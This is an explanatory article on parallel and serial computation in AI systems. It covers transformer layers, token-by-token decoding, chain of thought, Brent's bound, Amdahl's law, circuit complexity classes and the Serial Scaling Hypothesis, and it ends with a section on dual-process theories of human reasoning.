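# Parallel and serial computation in AI: what AI systems would gain from more parallel processing, and how hardware shapes the way they reason

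## Where AI systems already work in parallel and where they work step by step

In serial computation each step needs the result of the step before it, while in parallel computation many operations run at the same time because none needs another's result. Language models, the AI systems that read and write text, do both. They run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs) and similar chips, which have thousands of small arithmetic units and are fast only when most of those units are in use.

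How far a computation can run in parallel depends on its work, which is the total number of operations, and its depth, which is the length of the longest chain of operations that must follow one another. In *Deep Learning for Physicists*, Hanada (2026) gives language models a shopping problem that shows the difference. Five apples cost $15. Someone buys six apples and two oranges, pays with $50 and gets $20 back. How much does one orange cost? The solution takes five operations: 15 ÷ 5 = 3 for an apple, 6 × 3 = 18 for all the apples, 50 − 20 = 30 for the whole purchase, 30 − 18 = 12 for the oranges, and 12 ÷ 2 = 6 for one orange. The work is therefore 5, but the depth is 4, because 50 − 20 needs none of the other results and can run alongside the first division. Two calculators working in parallel could solve the problem in four steps instead of five, and adding more would not reduce the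 number further.

Chatbots write their answers one word at a time. This writing process is serial, which is why people often describe current AI that way. But for each word, a large model does tens of billions of multiplications and additions, most of them in parallel, and when a model trains on existing text there is no word-by-word loop.

### Inside a layer

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters, arranged in layers. A layer takes in a list of numbers (a vector) x and puts out another list y. Each output, or neuron, is a weighted sum of the inputs followed by a simple function σ, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero:

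y_i = σ(W_i1 x_1 + W_i2 x_2 + … + W_in x_n)

A layer computes all its outputs with one matrix multiplication, y = σ(Wx). No output y_i depends on another, so a chip can compute them all at once. The next layer has to wait for them because they are its inputs.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count the steps in a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps, a multiplication and then the activation function σ. The second takes four, because it must also add four numbers, which takes two rounds of adding in pairs. The output takes three. The number of sequential steps, or depth, is therefore 9, and the total number of operations, or work, is 47. If the hidden layers grow from 4 neurons to 4,096, the work rises to about 34 million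 operations, but the depth rises only to 29. Widening a network adds a lot of arithmetic but few sequential steps, which is why chips with many arithmetic units suit neural networks so well.

### One forward pass through a transformer

Most language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers.

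Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The original transformer used vectors of 512 numbers and added information about each token's position. A text of 1,000 tokens enters the model as 1,000 vectors side by side, and each layer processes them in two stages.

The attention stage moves information between positions. The layer multiplies each position's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The product of one position's query with another position's key scores how much the second matters to the first. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the position's new vector is the weighted sum of the values. For all positions together, the formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values and d is the length of a key. The original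 model ran eight of these attention operations in parallel in every layer. The feed-forward stage transforms each position's vector separately, using ordinary network layers like the ones above. After the last layer, one more matrix turns a position's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

A transformer runs its layers in order, but it can process all the positions within a layer at the same time. In the original transformer, the first feed-forward matrix in a layer turns 512 numbers into 2,048, which takes about a million multiplications per token. Vaswani and colleagues trained on batches of roughly 25,000 source tokens, so this one matrix required some 26 billion multiplications per batch, none of which depended on the result of another.

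Recurrent networks, the usual design before 2017, could not do this because they carry a running summary of the text. They compute the summary at word 500 from the summary at word 499, so a layer needs as many sequential steps as the text has words. The transformer, introduced by Vaswani and colleagues, reduced this to a constant number. The tradeoff, as Hanada points out, is that attention compares all pairs of positions, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. This tradeoff was already worthwhile on 2017 hardware, where the larger model trained in three and a half days on eight GPUs and beat every earlier system on an English–German translation test.

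### Training on existing text

A language model learns by predicting the next token in existing text. During training, it receives the correct previous tokens, a method called teacher forcing, so it can predict the token at position 501 without first predicting the one at position 500. A mask sets the attention weights on later positions to zero so that the model cannot see the tokens it is predicting, and a single forward pass gives a prediction at every position.

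Training is serial from one batch of text to the next, because the training program adjusts the parameters after each batch and the next batch needs the adjusted ones. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a 40-layer model that the Chinese company trained on 45 trillion tokens, at 100.6 million tokens per update, which makes roughly 447,000 updates in sequence. Each update goes forward through the 40 layers and then back through them to work out the corrections, so this pretraining took about 36 million layer computations in order, or one for every 1.25 million tokens.

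### Writing one token at a time

When the same model writes, it runs all 40 layers in order for every token. In autoregressive decoding, the model produces one token, the software appends it to the text, and the longer text becomes the input for the next token. The correct previous tokens are no longer supplied in advance, so the input at position 501 is the token the model produced at position 500, which does not exist until the last layer has finished.

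When a model answers a question, it reads the prompt in parallel, as in training, and then writes the answer serially. A Princeton University lecture gives timings for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, on Microsoft's cloud service. The first token takes one second, and later tokens follow at intervals of 20 milliseconds, so 1,000 tokens take about 20 seconds. Software stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens instead of recomputing them, so each pass has to process only the newest token. This saves a lot of computation but doesn't reduce the number of sequential steps.

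A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens runs 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 layers in sequence, because each needs the output of the one before. The same model reads a 1,000-token prompt in 100 sequential layers, because it processes the prompt's tokens in parallel. In general, the serial depth of decoding grows in proportion to the number of tokens times the number of layers (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026, *Full-bandwidth Transformer*).

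Each link in this chain is very wide. The larger model that DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, presents has 61 layers and uses 49 billion parameters for each token. By the rule of thumb in an online textbook chapter, How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token. That gives 98 billion operations for one token, or about 1.6 billion in each layer. (A layer is itself a short chain of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the depth of one forward pass of Google's Gemma 3 27B at no more than 11,662 simple operations, at its maximum text length.)

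Companies also run many users' requests through the model together. This raises throughput, the number of results per second across all users, but can increase latency, the time until one result is ready. How To Scale Your Model estimates the best possible times for a model with 30 billion parameters on 16 of Google's chips. Generating the next token for every text takes 2.5 milliseconds with 4 texts in progress and 21 milliseconds with 256. Throughput rises from about 1,600 to 12,000 tokens per second, but each user waits about eight times as long for the next token. Much of the parallelism in commercial AI is of this kind, and it doesn't make any single answer arrive sooner.

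Speculative decoding is a partial exception to generating one token at a time. A small module drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them in a single parallel pass. It can do this because the drafted tokens, like a training text, are already available. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* uses a version of this method. The speedup depends on how many of the drafted tokens the large model accepts.

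### Chain of thought

A forward pass uses the same number of layers for easy and hard questions, and information moves only upward through them. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes an error this can cause. The researchers told a 2025 Google model that Fred had taken the day off, pulled out his fishing pole and driven to the bank. When they asked about footwear, the model gave advice for a river bank. When they then asked whether Fred would find an ATM at this bank, it said that was highly likely. Their explanation is that the network settles on "river bank" only in its deeper layers, and the shallow layers that process the later words cannot read results from deeper layers. Newer models make this mistake much less often, but information still moves only upward through their layers.

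Only the token just written returns to the first layer. A choice among some 100,000 tokens carries about 17 bits, much less information than the final layer's vector of thousands of numbers, which standard decoding discards, as Wang and colleagues note. Still, a model that writes down an intermediate result can read it back in at the first layer and use the full depth of the network for the next step. The text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer is called its chain of thought.

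In February 2025 Hanada asked ChatGPT for the price of the orange without any reasoning, and it answered $5. When asked to explain its reasoning, it worked through the five operations one by one and reached $6. One conversation proves little, but he also reproduces an earlier experiment on arithmetic word problems. The model got 17.7% right with no added prompt and 74.5% with "Let's think about this logically" after the question. An irrelevant remark about a good restaurant left the score at 17.5%, so the improvement comes from the steps the model goes on to write, not from the extra words in the prompt themselves.

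Reasoning models are language models trained to write long chains of thought without any such prompt. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed. DeepSeek's researchers rewarded a precursor of R1 for correct final answers in the required format, and its responses grew longer as training went on. Another group built a model called s1 and lengthened its reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. In one example, s1 counted two r's in "raspberry", then found the third after the "Wait". Longer serial chains improved the answers in both projects. They also made training involve more serial writing, because a model has to write out each attempt before it can be scored, though many attempts can run at once.

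### Where more parallelism can go

A chain of thought solves the orange problem more serially than necessary. The problem has a depth of 4, but the chain writes out all five operations in a row, along with every word in between. Standard decoding "serializes every token and every intermediate thought" (*Parason*, 2026), whether or not one depends on another. Engineers can look for parallelism at several levels.

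Designers can add parallel computation within each step by making layers wider, which doesn't change the number of steps. Current models already use parallelism most heavily at this level.

Text diffusion models write many tokens at once by starting from noise and refining a whole stretch of text over several rounds. If 50 rounds were enough for 1,000 tokens, a 100-layer model would run 5,000 layers in sequence, compared with 100,000 if it wrote one token at a time.

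A model can follow several chains of thought at the same time. In the basic form, which *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) calls parallel thinking, the model writes several independent solutions, and a vote or a separate scoring model selects one answer. The model still writes each solution token by token, so ten solutions require ten times the work and take at least as long as the slowest one. *Parason* distinguishes these alternative attempts from subtasks that are all needed for the answer, such as calculating the cost of the apples and the total paid. Parallel attempts save time if the model would otherwise make them one after another, but only parallel subtasks shorten a chain that it would have to write anyway.

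An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by searching the web or running a program. Several agents, running copies of one or more models, can divide up a task and exchange results. A single agent spends much of its time waiting for its tools, and *Second Thought* (2026) has it use that time to keep reasoning while it acts and observes.

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before producing a token, so 25 layers used four times give the depth of 100. The added serial steps may help with problems that need more of them than one forward pass provides. A faster chip shortens each step without changing the number of steps. At 2 milliseconds per token instead of 20, a 1,000-token answer takes 2 seconds instead of 20. A model that writes ten tokens every 20 milliseconds would finish in the same time, so a user could not tell the two apart. If both models have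 100 layers, though, the one writing a token at a time goes through 100,000 layers in order, while the one writing ten at a time goes through 10,000.

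## Which problems more processors can speed up, and which they cannot

Two calculators cut the orange problem from five steps to four, and a third would have nothing to do. The problem's work and depth set that limit, and the same two numbers limit the speed of any computation.

### Work, depth and Brent's bound

Write W for the work, D for the depth and T for the time a computation takes on p processors, counting each operation as one step. T cannot be less than W/p, because p processors do at most p operations in a step. It cannot be less than D either, because the longest chain has to run in order. Richard Brent showed in 1974 that a simple schedule comes close to both limits:

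T ≤ W/p + D

To see why, we can group the operations into D levels, so that each operation needs results only from earlier levels. With p processors, a level of w operations takes w/p steps, rounded up, which is less than w/p + 1. Adding up the steps for all D levels gives the bound. The bound leaves out the time data takes to travel between processors, which on real chips can be longer than the time spent on arithmetic.

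Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions. Keeping a running total means doing them one after another, but adding in pairs gives 512 sums in the first round, 256 in the next and a single total after 10 rounds. With 512 processors, the sum therefore takes 10 steps instead of 1,023. With 32 processors it takes 36 steps, which is below the upper limit of 42 given by Brent's bound.

Applying a function f 1,000 times, each time to its previous output, has a work of 1,000 and a depth of 1,000, so a million processors take 1,000 steps, the same as one processor. Extra processors can speed up a method by a factor of at most W/D, which is about 102 for the sum and 1 for the repeated function. Autoregressive decoding is also a repeated function, where f is a whole forward pass and its input is the text so far.

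But depth depends on the method, and a problem may have a shallower method than the obvious one. If f adds 7, then applying it 1,000 times adds 7,000. If f multiplies by a and adds b, then applying it twice to x gives a²x + ab + b, which is again x times one number plus another. A computer can merge 1,000 such functions in pairs, then keep merging the results in pairs until a single formula remains after 10 rounds. Most functions don't merge like this, because the formula gets longer with each application.

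It can be hard to tell whether more processors would speed up a problem. The usual way to compute a determinant, a single number that summarizes a square table of numbers, is Gaussian elimination, which clears one column after another. For a 1,000 × 1,000 table, that takes about 1,000 rounds in order. But the determinant of an n × n table can also be computed by circuits of moderate size whose depth grows only as (log n)². This follows from results that Lance Fortnow brings together in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Logarithms here are to base 2, so (log 1,000)² is about 100.

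### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl gave the best-known form of the limit in 1967. If a share q of a job can run in parallel and the rest cannot, p processors speed it up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − q) + q/p)

Suppose a job takes one processor an hour, and 95% of the work can be split among processors. A hundred processors cut those 57 minutes to 34 seconds, but the other 3 minutes remain, so the job takes about 3.6 minutes and runs 16.8 times faster. A thousand processors make it 19.6 times faster, and adding more can never make it more than 20 times faster.

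An undated Foresight Institute post applies the law to intelligence as a whole. If intelligence is a strongly serial task, parallel chips won't help much, and if it is parallel, the hardware for AI is "basically here". The post concludes that it is parallel, because the brain is massively parallel and because vision, statistics and search all suit graphics chips. But this two-way division is too coarse, because the serial share differs a lot between tasks such as recognizing a face and checking a long proof. A task that is half serial can never run more than twice as fast, however much parallel chips speed up the other half.

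Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with a bigger machine usually take on a bigger job, and that the parallel part is what grows. If the 57 minutes of parallel work grow a hundredfold and the 3 serial minutes don't, 100 processors finish in one hour a job that would take one processor 95 hours. Neural networks have grown roughly this way, with much wider layers and far more text but only moderately more layers. So the law strictly limits how fast a machine can answer a given question, but sets a much looser limit on how much work a larger machine can do in the same time.

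### Whether parallelism matters for intelligence

A single processor can imitate p processors by doing one operation for each of them in turn. It takes up to p times as long and gets the same results. A serial machine with enough time and memory can therefore compute everything a parallel machine can.

Philosophers have argued over what this means for AI. Andrew Boucher claimed in 1997 that "parallel computation is fundamentally different from sequential computation", and saw this as a reason to doubt that AI could produce a genuinely intelligent machine. Bringsjord (2001), in *In computation, parallel is nothing, physical everything*, replied that parallelism is irrelevant. He thought Boucher had instead noticed that physical computation can differ from textbook computation, whether serial or parallel. Bringsjord concluded from this that human cognition may be uncomputable.

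The imitation argument supports Bringsjord on what machines can compute. (His conclusion about human cognition is separate and depends on physics rather than parallelism.) But the argument leaves out time. A serial machine that imitated 30 billion processors of its own speed would need about a thousand years for each second of theirs, which is far too slow to drive a car. One processor that runs p times faster can do whatever p slower processors do in the same time, but the slower processors cannot always keep up with the fast one, as the repeated function shows. Serial speed is therefore more versatile, but engineers rely on parallelism because it has become much cheaper to add.

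### Problems that shallow circuits can solve

Theorists study circuits to find out which problems have a shallow method. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes in bits and outputs one bit. The gates can be the usual AND, OR and NOT gates, or majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length n, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each length. Theorists look at how the size and depth of these circuits grow with n. Growth is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³.

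TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can solve. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) defines the class with a single depth limit for all input lengths, so the circuit for a million bits may be far wider than the one for a thousand but must stay within the same depth limit. Sorting a list, multiplying two long numbers and adding up a list are all in TC0. The sum above took 10 rounds because each addition combined only two numbers, whereas a majority gate can have any number of inputs and still counts as one step.

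In the larger class TC, the depth may grow as a fixed power of log n. For a million bits, log n is about 20 and its square about 400, so these circuits are still very shallow for their size. The class P contains every problem that an ordinary serial computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem parallel if it is in TC and inherently serial if it is not. As long as one simple program can generate the circuits for every input length, TC0 lies inside TC and TC lies inside P. Most theorists believe that each class is larger than the one inside it, but nobody has proved it.

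Suppose five cups stand in a row, a list of n instructions swaps them two at a time, and the problem is to find their final order. Each instruction is a function from one order of the cups to another, and two such functions merge into a third that is no bigger. The final order is therefore ready after about log n rounds of merging, which puts the problem in TC, though it is probably not in TC0. *Outcome-Based RL* names problems of this type, composing elements of "non-solvable" groups, as candidates for showing that logarithmic depth can do more than constant depth.

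The circuit value problem is the standard candidate for a problem that is in P but not in TC. The task is to compute a circuit's output from its plan and its input bits. The obvious method works through the gates in order, which may take as many steps as there are gates. A simple, highly parallel translation turns any computation in P into an instance of this problem, so if the circuit value problem were in TC, everything in P would be too. Theorists call problems in P with this property P-complete, and they have compiled a long list of them. P-completeness is the best evidence anyone has that a problem is inherently serial, but it is proof only if P is larger than TC.

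### Why a forward pass is shallow

A transformer's forward pass consists of weighted sums, products and comparisons. If the numbers have limited precision, constant-depth threshold circuits can carry out each of these operations, and therefore a whole layer. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider but does not add layers, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 in a single pass. Liu and colleagues cite proofs of this by William Merrill, David Chiang and others for transformers, ordinary layered networks and linear state-space models such as Mamba.

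Mamba, which people often describe as a recurrent network, carries a summary from each token to the next, but it updates the summary by multiplying and adding, like the function ax + b above. A chip can merge such updates in pairs instead of running them in order. This makes the model fast to train but also confines it to TC0.

Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal suspected in 2023 that any architecture as parallelizable as the transformer has similar limits, because a model that processes a text of any length in a few rounds can solve only problems that a few rounds are enough to solve. They called this the parallelism tradeoff. Mozer and colleagues reach the same conclusion by considering how a model would have to be designed to avoid those limits. To keep track of any changing situation through a text of any length, a model has to feed its own results back into itself in order, so its designers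 can't train it on all positions of a text at once. That kind of training made the transformer's rapid growth possible.

However, the number of layers needed is often small. Mozer and colleagues cite a later result by Merrill and Sabharwal that log n layers are enough to recognize any regular language in strings of length n. Regular languages are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize, and the cup puzzle amounts to one of them. Log n layers are also enough to tell whether two points in a network of n points are connected. Other researchers found that following objects through n changes takes about log n layers, or about 20 for a million changes. DeepSeek's larger model has 61 layers. These proofs show only that suitable weights exist, and Mozer and colleagues point out that training may not find them.

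The depth limit does not explain every failure in which a model seems to lose track. Mozer and colleagues asked the fast version of Google's Gemini 3 to think of a number from 1 to 100 and to answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". Its answers placed the number below 60, then below 41, and then above 70. A version that first reasons in writing did no better in their example. It chose 42, then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. A shortage of serial steps does not explain either error, because these comparisons need far fewer steps than one forward pass provides.

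### What chain of thought adds

A chain of thought adds depth in proportion to its length, as the circuit value problem illustrates. Suppose a circuit has 500 gates and the model writes the output of one gate per token. For each token, it looks up two values it has already written and combines them, which takes only a few layers. After 500 tokens it has the answer, even if the circuit is one long chain and the model has far fewer than 500 layers.

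Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved a general form of this in 2024. They showed that a transformer of fixed depth can use T tokens of reasoning to solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. In the same year, Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the length of the reasoning chain affects which problems a slightly modified transformer can solve.

| Length of the chain for an input of n tokens | Example for n = 1,000 | What a transformer of fixed depth can then solve |
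|---|---|---|
| No chain | 0 tokens | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | 10 tokens | Slightly more |
| Proportional to n | 1,000 tokens | All regular languages, including the cup puzzle |
| Any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 tokens for n² | Exactly the problems in P |

The gains in the middle of the table depend on TC0 being smaller than the classes above it, which is believed but not proven. If it were not smaller, a transformer might solve the cup puzzle without a chain of thought. Again, the results concern what a transformer could do with some set of weights, not what a given model has learned.

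Chain of thought is an inefficient way to get depth. In the construction above, the model uses a whole forward pass to compute a single gate. The chain is also serial even when the problem could be solved in parallel, so adding up 1,024 numbers in pairs would mean writing 1,023 sums one after another. Looped transformers add depth without writing out intermediate steps.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

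Liu and colleagues use this theory to argue that future progress in AI reasoning, decision making and predicting systems that change over time will require more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They want model designers to bring back recurrence and chipmakers to build faster sequential processors.

Liu and colleagues start from the theorem that networks of fixed depth stay within TC0, which they extend to diffusion models, with exceptions that matter for text. They then assume that P contains problems outside TC, and propose that many of the problems people want AI to solve are among them. If so, fixed-depth networks must fail on large cases of these problems unless something adds serial steps. They call such networks "provably incapable" of solving their example problems in general, which is too strong because the proof depends on the assumption about P. Most theorists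 share that assumption, so the more interesting dispute is over the examples.

The simplest example is Rule 110, which updates a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. All the cells update at once, each based on its own value and those of its two neighbors. A cell becomes 0 if the three read 000, 100 or 111, and otherwise it becomes 1. Theorists have proved that this rule can carry out any computation, and Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that predicting its cells is P-complete. Liu and colleagues conclude that the only way to find a cell in row N is to compute the rows in sequence.

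A P-complete problem is "inherently serial" only in a technical sense, and parallel hardware can still speed it up greatly. A cell in row 1,000 depends on about a million cell updates, and all the updates within a row can run in parallel. The work is thus 1,000,000 and the depth 1,000, so by Brent's bound 1,000 processors finish in at most 2,000 steps, at least 500 times faster than one. The depth can also be reduced. A table that lists the cell each block of 11 cells produces five rows later has only 2,048 entries, and it lets a computer jump five rows at a time, with 200 successive lookups instead of 1,000. P-completeness does make it very unlikely that any method has a depth that grows only as a power of log N.

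Many-body mechanics is closer to practical use. The problem is to predict where many particles will be at a later time T, given their current positions and speeds. In 1982 Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed how to build a computer from billiard balls that bounce off walls and one another, and in 1990 Cristopher Moore did something similar with a particle moving smoothly in a field of forces. An exact method for predicting every such system would therefore have to predict every computation. Liu and colleagues apply this to video. A model that keeps a full record of where everything is can produce the next frame with little computation. But if a ball rolls behind a sofa and the model has kept no record of it, the model has to recompute the motion from the last frame that showed the ball. They suggest this helps explain why generated videos often break the laws of physics.

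The hardness result concerns the worst case, though, and few scenes contain billiard balls arranged as logic gates. Liu and colleagues grant that a parallel method may cover most cases that occur in practice, and that an approximate answer may be enough. If two bodies orbit each other, a computer can use a formula to find their positions at any date without calculating the steps in between. An engineer can calculate the pressure of a gas without tracing the path of any molecule. Even an exact simulation can do much of its work in parallel, since 1,000 particles that attract one another form 499,500 pairs, and a computer can calculate all the pairwise forces in a time step at once.

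Liu and colleagues prove that some sequential decision problems, in which an agent moves from state to state and collects rewards, are inherently serial. In the problems they construct, even a policy that only comes close to the best possible result requires serial computation, so accepting an approximate answer does not avoid it. They built these problems for the proof, however, and the theorem does not establish how common such problems are in robotics or business.

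Liu and colleagues also argue that learning a good policy is serial. Common training methods estimate how much reward a policy will bring, and the reward at step 500 depends on the state at step 500, which depends on step 499. Running many trials at once makes the average more reliable but doesn't make any one trial shorter. In principle, a computer could guess whole trials at random and check all their steps in parallel. But if each step has two equally likely outcomes, a guess at 50 steps is right about once in 10¹⁵ tries. Practitioners usually use an approximate estimate instead, looking only a limited number of steps ahead and using a learned guess for the rest. Liu and colleagues accept this as a useful way to limit the depth of the computation.

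Liu and colleagues' last example is mathematical questions. A word problem such as the one with the oranges amounts to a small circuit of arithmetic operations, and evaluating such circuits in general is P-complete. But the problems in GSM8K, the collection of grade-school exercises they discuss, take only two to eight steps. A neural network with dozens of layers has room for that in one pass, so if it fails without a chain of thought, the reason lies in what it has learned. The theory concerns what happens as problems grow without limit, so it is more relevant to a proof with thousands of dependent steps.

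### What the experiments add

The hypothesis also leads to predictions about problems of ordinary size, and Liu and colleagues support them with results from other groups. Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck found that, on four sets of competition mathematics problems, one long chain of thought always did better than a majority vote among several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. The group that built s1 found the same on PhD-level science questions. Voting stopped helping at some point, while longer chains kept improving the score until they filled the model's context window.

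In both comparisons, with the same number of tokens, a model did better by continuing a line of thought than by starting again. But both tested only the weakest kind of parallel reasoning, in which separate attempts exchange no results and their answers are combined by vote. A problem can't be divided among such attempts, so the experiments don't show what cooperating parallel workers could do.

A test with simulated robots separates the effects of depth and width more clearly. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, a 2025 paper whose data Liu and colleagues replot, trained networks to control a humanoid body. A network with 8 layers of 256 neurons beat one with 4 layers of 4,096 neurons, although the wider network has more than a hundred times as many weights between its layers. Both networks have constant depth, so the theorems about TC0 don't distinguish between them. The result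 is evidence that depth is useful well before any asymptotic limit applies.

Liu and colleagues also cite the board game Hex, where programs play better the more positions they examine before a move. This is weaker support, because only part of the extra work has to happen in order. A program can examine many branches at once, and the Foresight Institute's post lists the tree searches of chess programs among the techniques that suit parallel hardware.

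### Problems with too much work

Some problems divide easily among processors but remain out of reach because there are too many possibilities to check. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow imagines an engineer at Meta who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Each processor can check its own groups of 300, but 3 billion users form more than 10^2,200 such groups, and a million processors would make the search only a million times faster. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group.

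This is a problem in NP, the class in which a proposed solution is easy to check. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, and so has an efficient method. Liu and colleagues exclude problems beyond P from their hypothesis, because for those problems the amount of computation matters more than its order. Their opening example, Sudoku, fits poorly with this exclusion. They describe hard Sudokus as long chains of dependent steps, but Sudoku generalized to grids of any size is one of the hardest problems in NP, and a program can explore many guesses at the same time.

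Parallel processors can still greatly speed up particular cases. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts how, on March 18, 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a very short round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Proving that no shorter trip exists would have taken one computer about 85 years, but researchers spread the calculation over many machines and finished in May 2004, 14 months after Helsgaun found the route.

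### Which separations are still unproved

The argument that some problems are inherently serial assumes that TC0 is separate from the classes just above it and that TC is separate from P. Neither separation had been proved as of early December 2026, although AI systems had proved enough results about the limits of computation that year to make such proofs seem possible.

At the start of the year, *Outcome-Based RL* described the separation of constant from logarithmic depth as widely believed but unproved. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) reported that theorists could not prove any explicit problem too hard for threshold circuits deeper than a small constant, and had no strong bounds even at depth three. OpenAI then made the first advance in four decades on depth-three circuits without majority gates, which are weaker than threshold circuits. It gave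 a function that needs such circuits to grow faster than 2 to the power √n in size, and *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) strengthens the bounds for constant-depth circuits further. Raising the exponent for depth three from √n to beyond n/log log n would prove that some explicit problem has no circuits of linear size and logarithmic depth, though that would still be a long way from separating TC0 from TC.

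The most prominent result came on November 23, when Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP. VP and VNP are classes of polynomials, and the circuits that compute them add and multiply numbers instead of handling bits. The proofs concern the permanent, which has the same formula as the determinant except that every term has a plus sign. Anthropic's proof shows that circuits for the permanent of an n × n table need a size of at least 2 to the power of a constant times (log n)^(4/3), which grows faster than any polynomial in n. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI's exponent is 5/4 instead of 4/3.

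This does not show that any problem is inherently serial. Every circuit in VP has an equivalent of polynomial size with a depth of about (log n)², as Fortnow notes, so no polynomial in VP is inherently serial. The corresponding theorem for circuits that work on bits would be that shallow circuits of polynomial size cannot count the solutions of problems in NP. Fortnow calls that a major separation and explains that VP ≠ VNP does not imply it, because circuits on bits may be much more powerful than circuits that can only add and multiply.

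A day later OpenAI settled roughly how many operations arithmetic circuits need to multiply matrices, the main operation in neural networks. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, and methods exist that come close to this. William Gasarch points out in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that nobody has proved the bound for circuits that operate on bits. The bound applies to the work, not the depth. Even the schoolbook method for two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices has a depth of only 11, with one round of multiplications and ten of additions.

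OpenAI's manuscript on matrices also contains a result about ordinary circuits on bits that the company had not announced. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed it while reading the proof. By their analysis, checking whether a list of n items contains a duplicate takes at least n(log n)^a gates for some positive constant a. Earlier bounds for comparable problems were only proportional to n. Proving that TC is smaller than P would require a much larger gap than this power of log n. The proof would have to show that some problem in P needs more than polynomially many gates at any depth that is a power of log n.

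Experts disagree about how soon larger separations will follow. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote on November 25 that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Fortnow wrote on December 3 that he did not expect people or machines to find one in his lifetime, because nobody has a good approach. Even a proof that NP is larger than P would not establish the assumption behind the Serial Scaling Hypothesis, which is that P is larger than TC.

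## Fast intuitive answers and slow reasoning, in people and in models

A transformer can answer in one shallow pass or write a chain of thought as long as the problem needs. People also have fast and slow ways of reaching answers, and AI researchers often call the fast one "intuition". An answer is intuitive if a person or machine reaches it by matching the situation against a wide range of patterns learned beforehand, in far fewer serial steps than it would take to work the answer out.

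A chess master who glances at a board and sees a good move is using intuition in this sense. In a 1973 experiment by William Chase and Herbert Simon, a master who looked at a position from a real game for five seconds could replace about 16 pieces correctly from memory, while a beginner could replace about 4. When the pieces were placed randomly, the master lost nearly all of this advantage. The advantage came from patterns learned over years of play rather than from a better general memory for chess pieces.

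Processing can be parallel without being intuitive. In a conventional weather simulation, thousands of processors each calculate the wind and temperature for their own patch of the atmosphere. But the simulation follows equations instead of learned patterns, and it has to finish each time step before it starts the next, so a ten-day forecast in ten-minute steps takes 1,440 steps in sequence. GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind trained on about four decades of past weather, uses learned patterns to cover the same ten days in 40 steps, which is much closer to intuition.

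"Intuitive" and "unreadable" mean different things. Someone who multiplies 47 × 36 in their head may compute 47 × 30 = 1,410, then 47 × 6 = 282, then add them to get 1,692. Nobody else sees these steps, and with practice the person may stop noticing them too, because skills become harder to inspect consciously as they become automatic, as *Perspectives in Memory Research* notes. The calculation is still serial even when its steps are hidden. Recalling that 7 × 8 = 56 is intuitive and has no intermediate steps.

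### Dual-process theory and its critics

Psychologists have long divided thinking into two kinds. Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans proposed a version of this dual-process theory in 1975, Keith Stanovich and Richard West later introduced the names System 1 and System 2, and Daniel Kahneman popularized them in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). System 1 is fast, automatic and effortless, and System 2 is slow and deliberate. In the standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, though the right answer is 5. According to the theory, System 1 produces the answer of 10 cents, and people give it without using System 2 to check it.

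Critics object that the features in these lists don't always go together. A skilled driver, for example, changes gear on purpose but without thinking about it. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that there is little evidence that the features form two distinct groups. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer had argued earlier that intuitive and deliberate judgments can follow the same rules. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested the idea that slow thinking corrects fast thinking. They asked people to answer under time pressure while memorizing a pattern, then let them think again. Many of those who ended with the right answer had already given it the first time.

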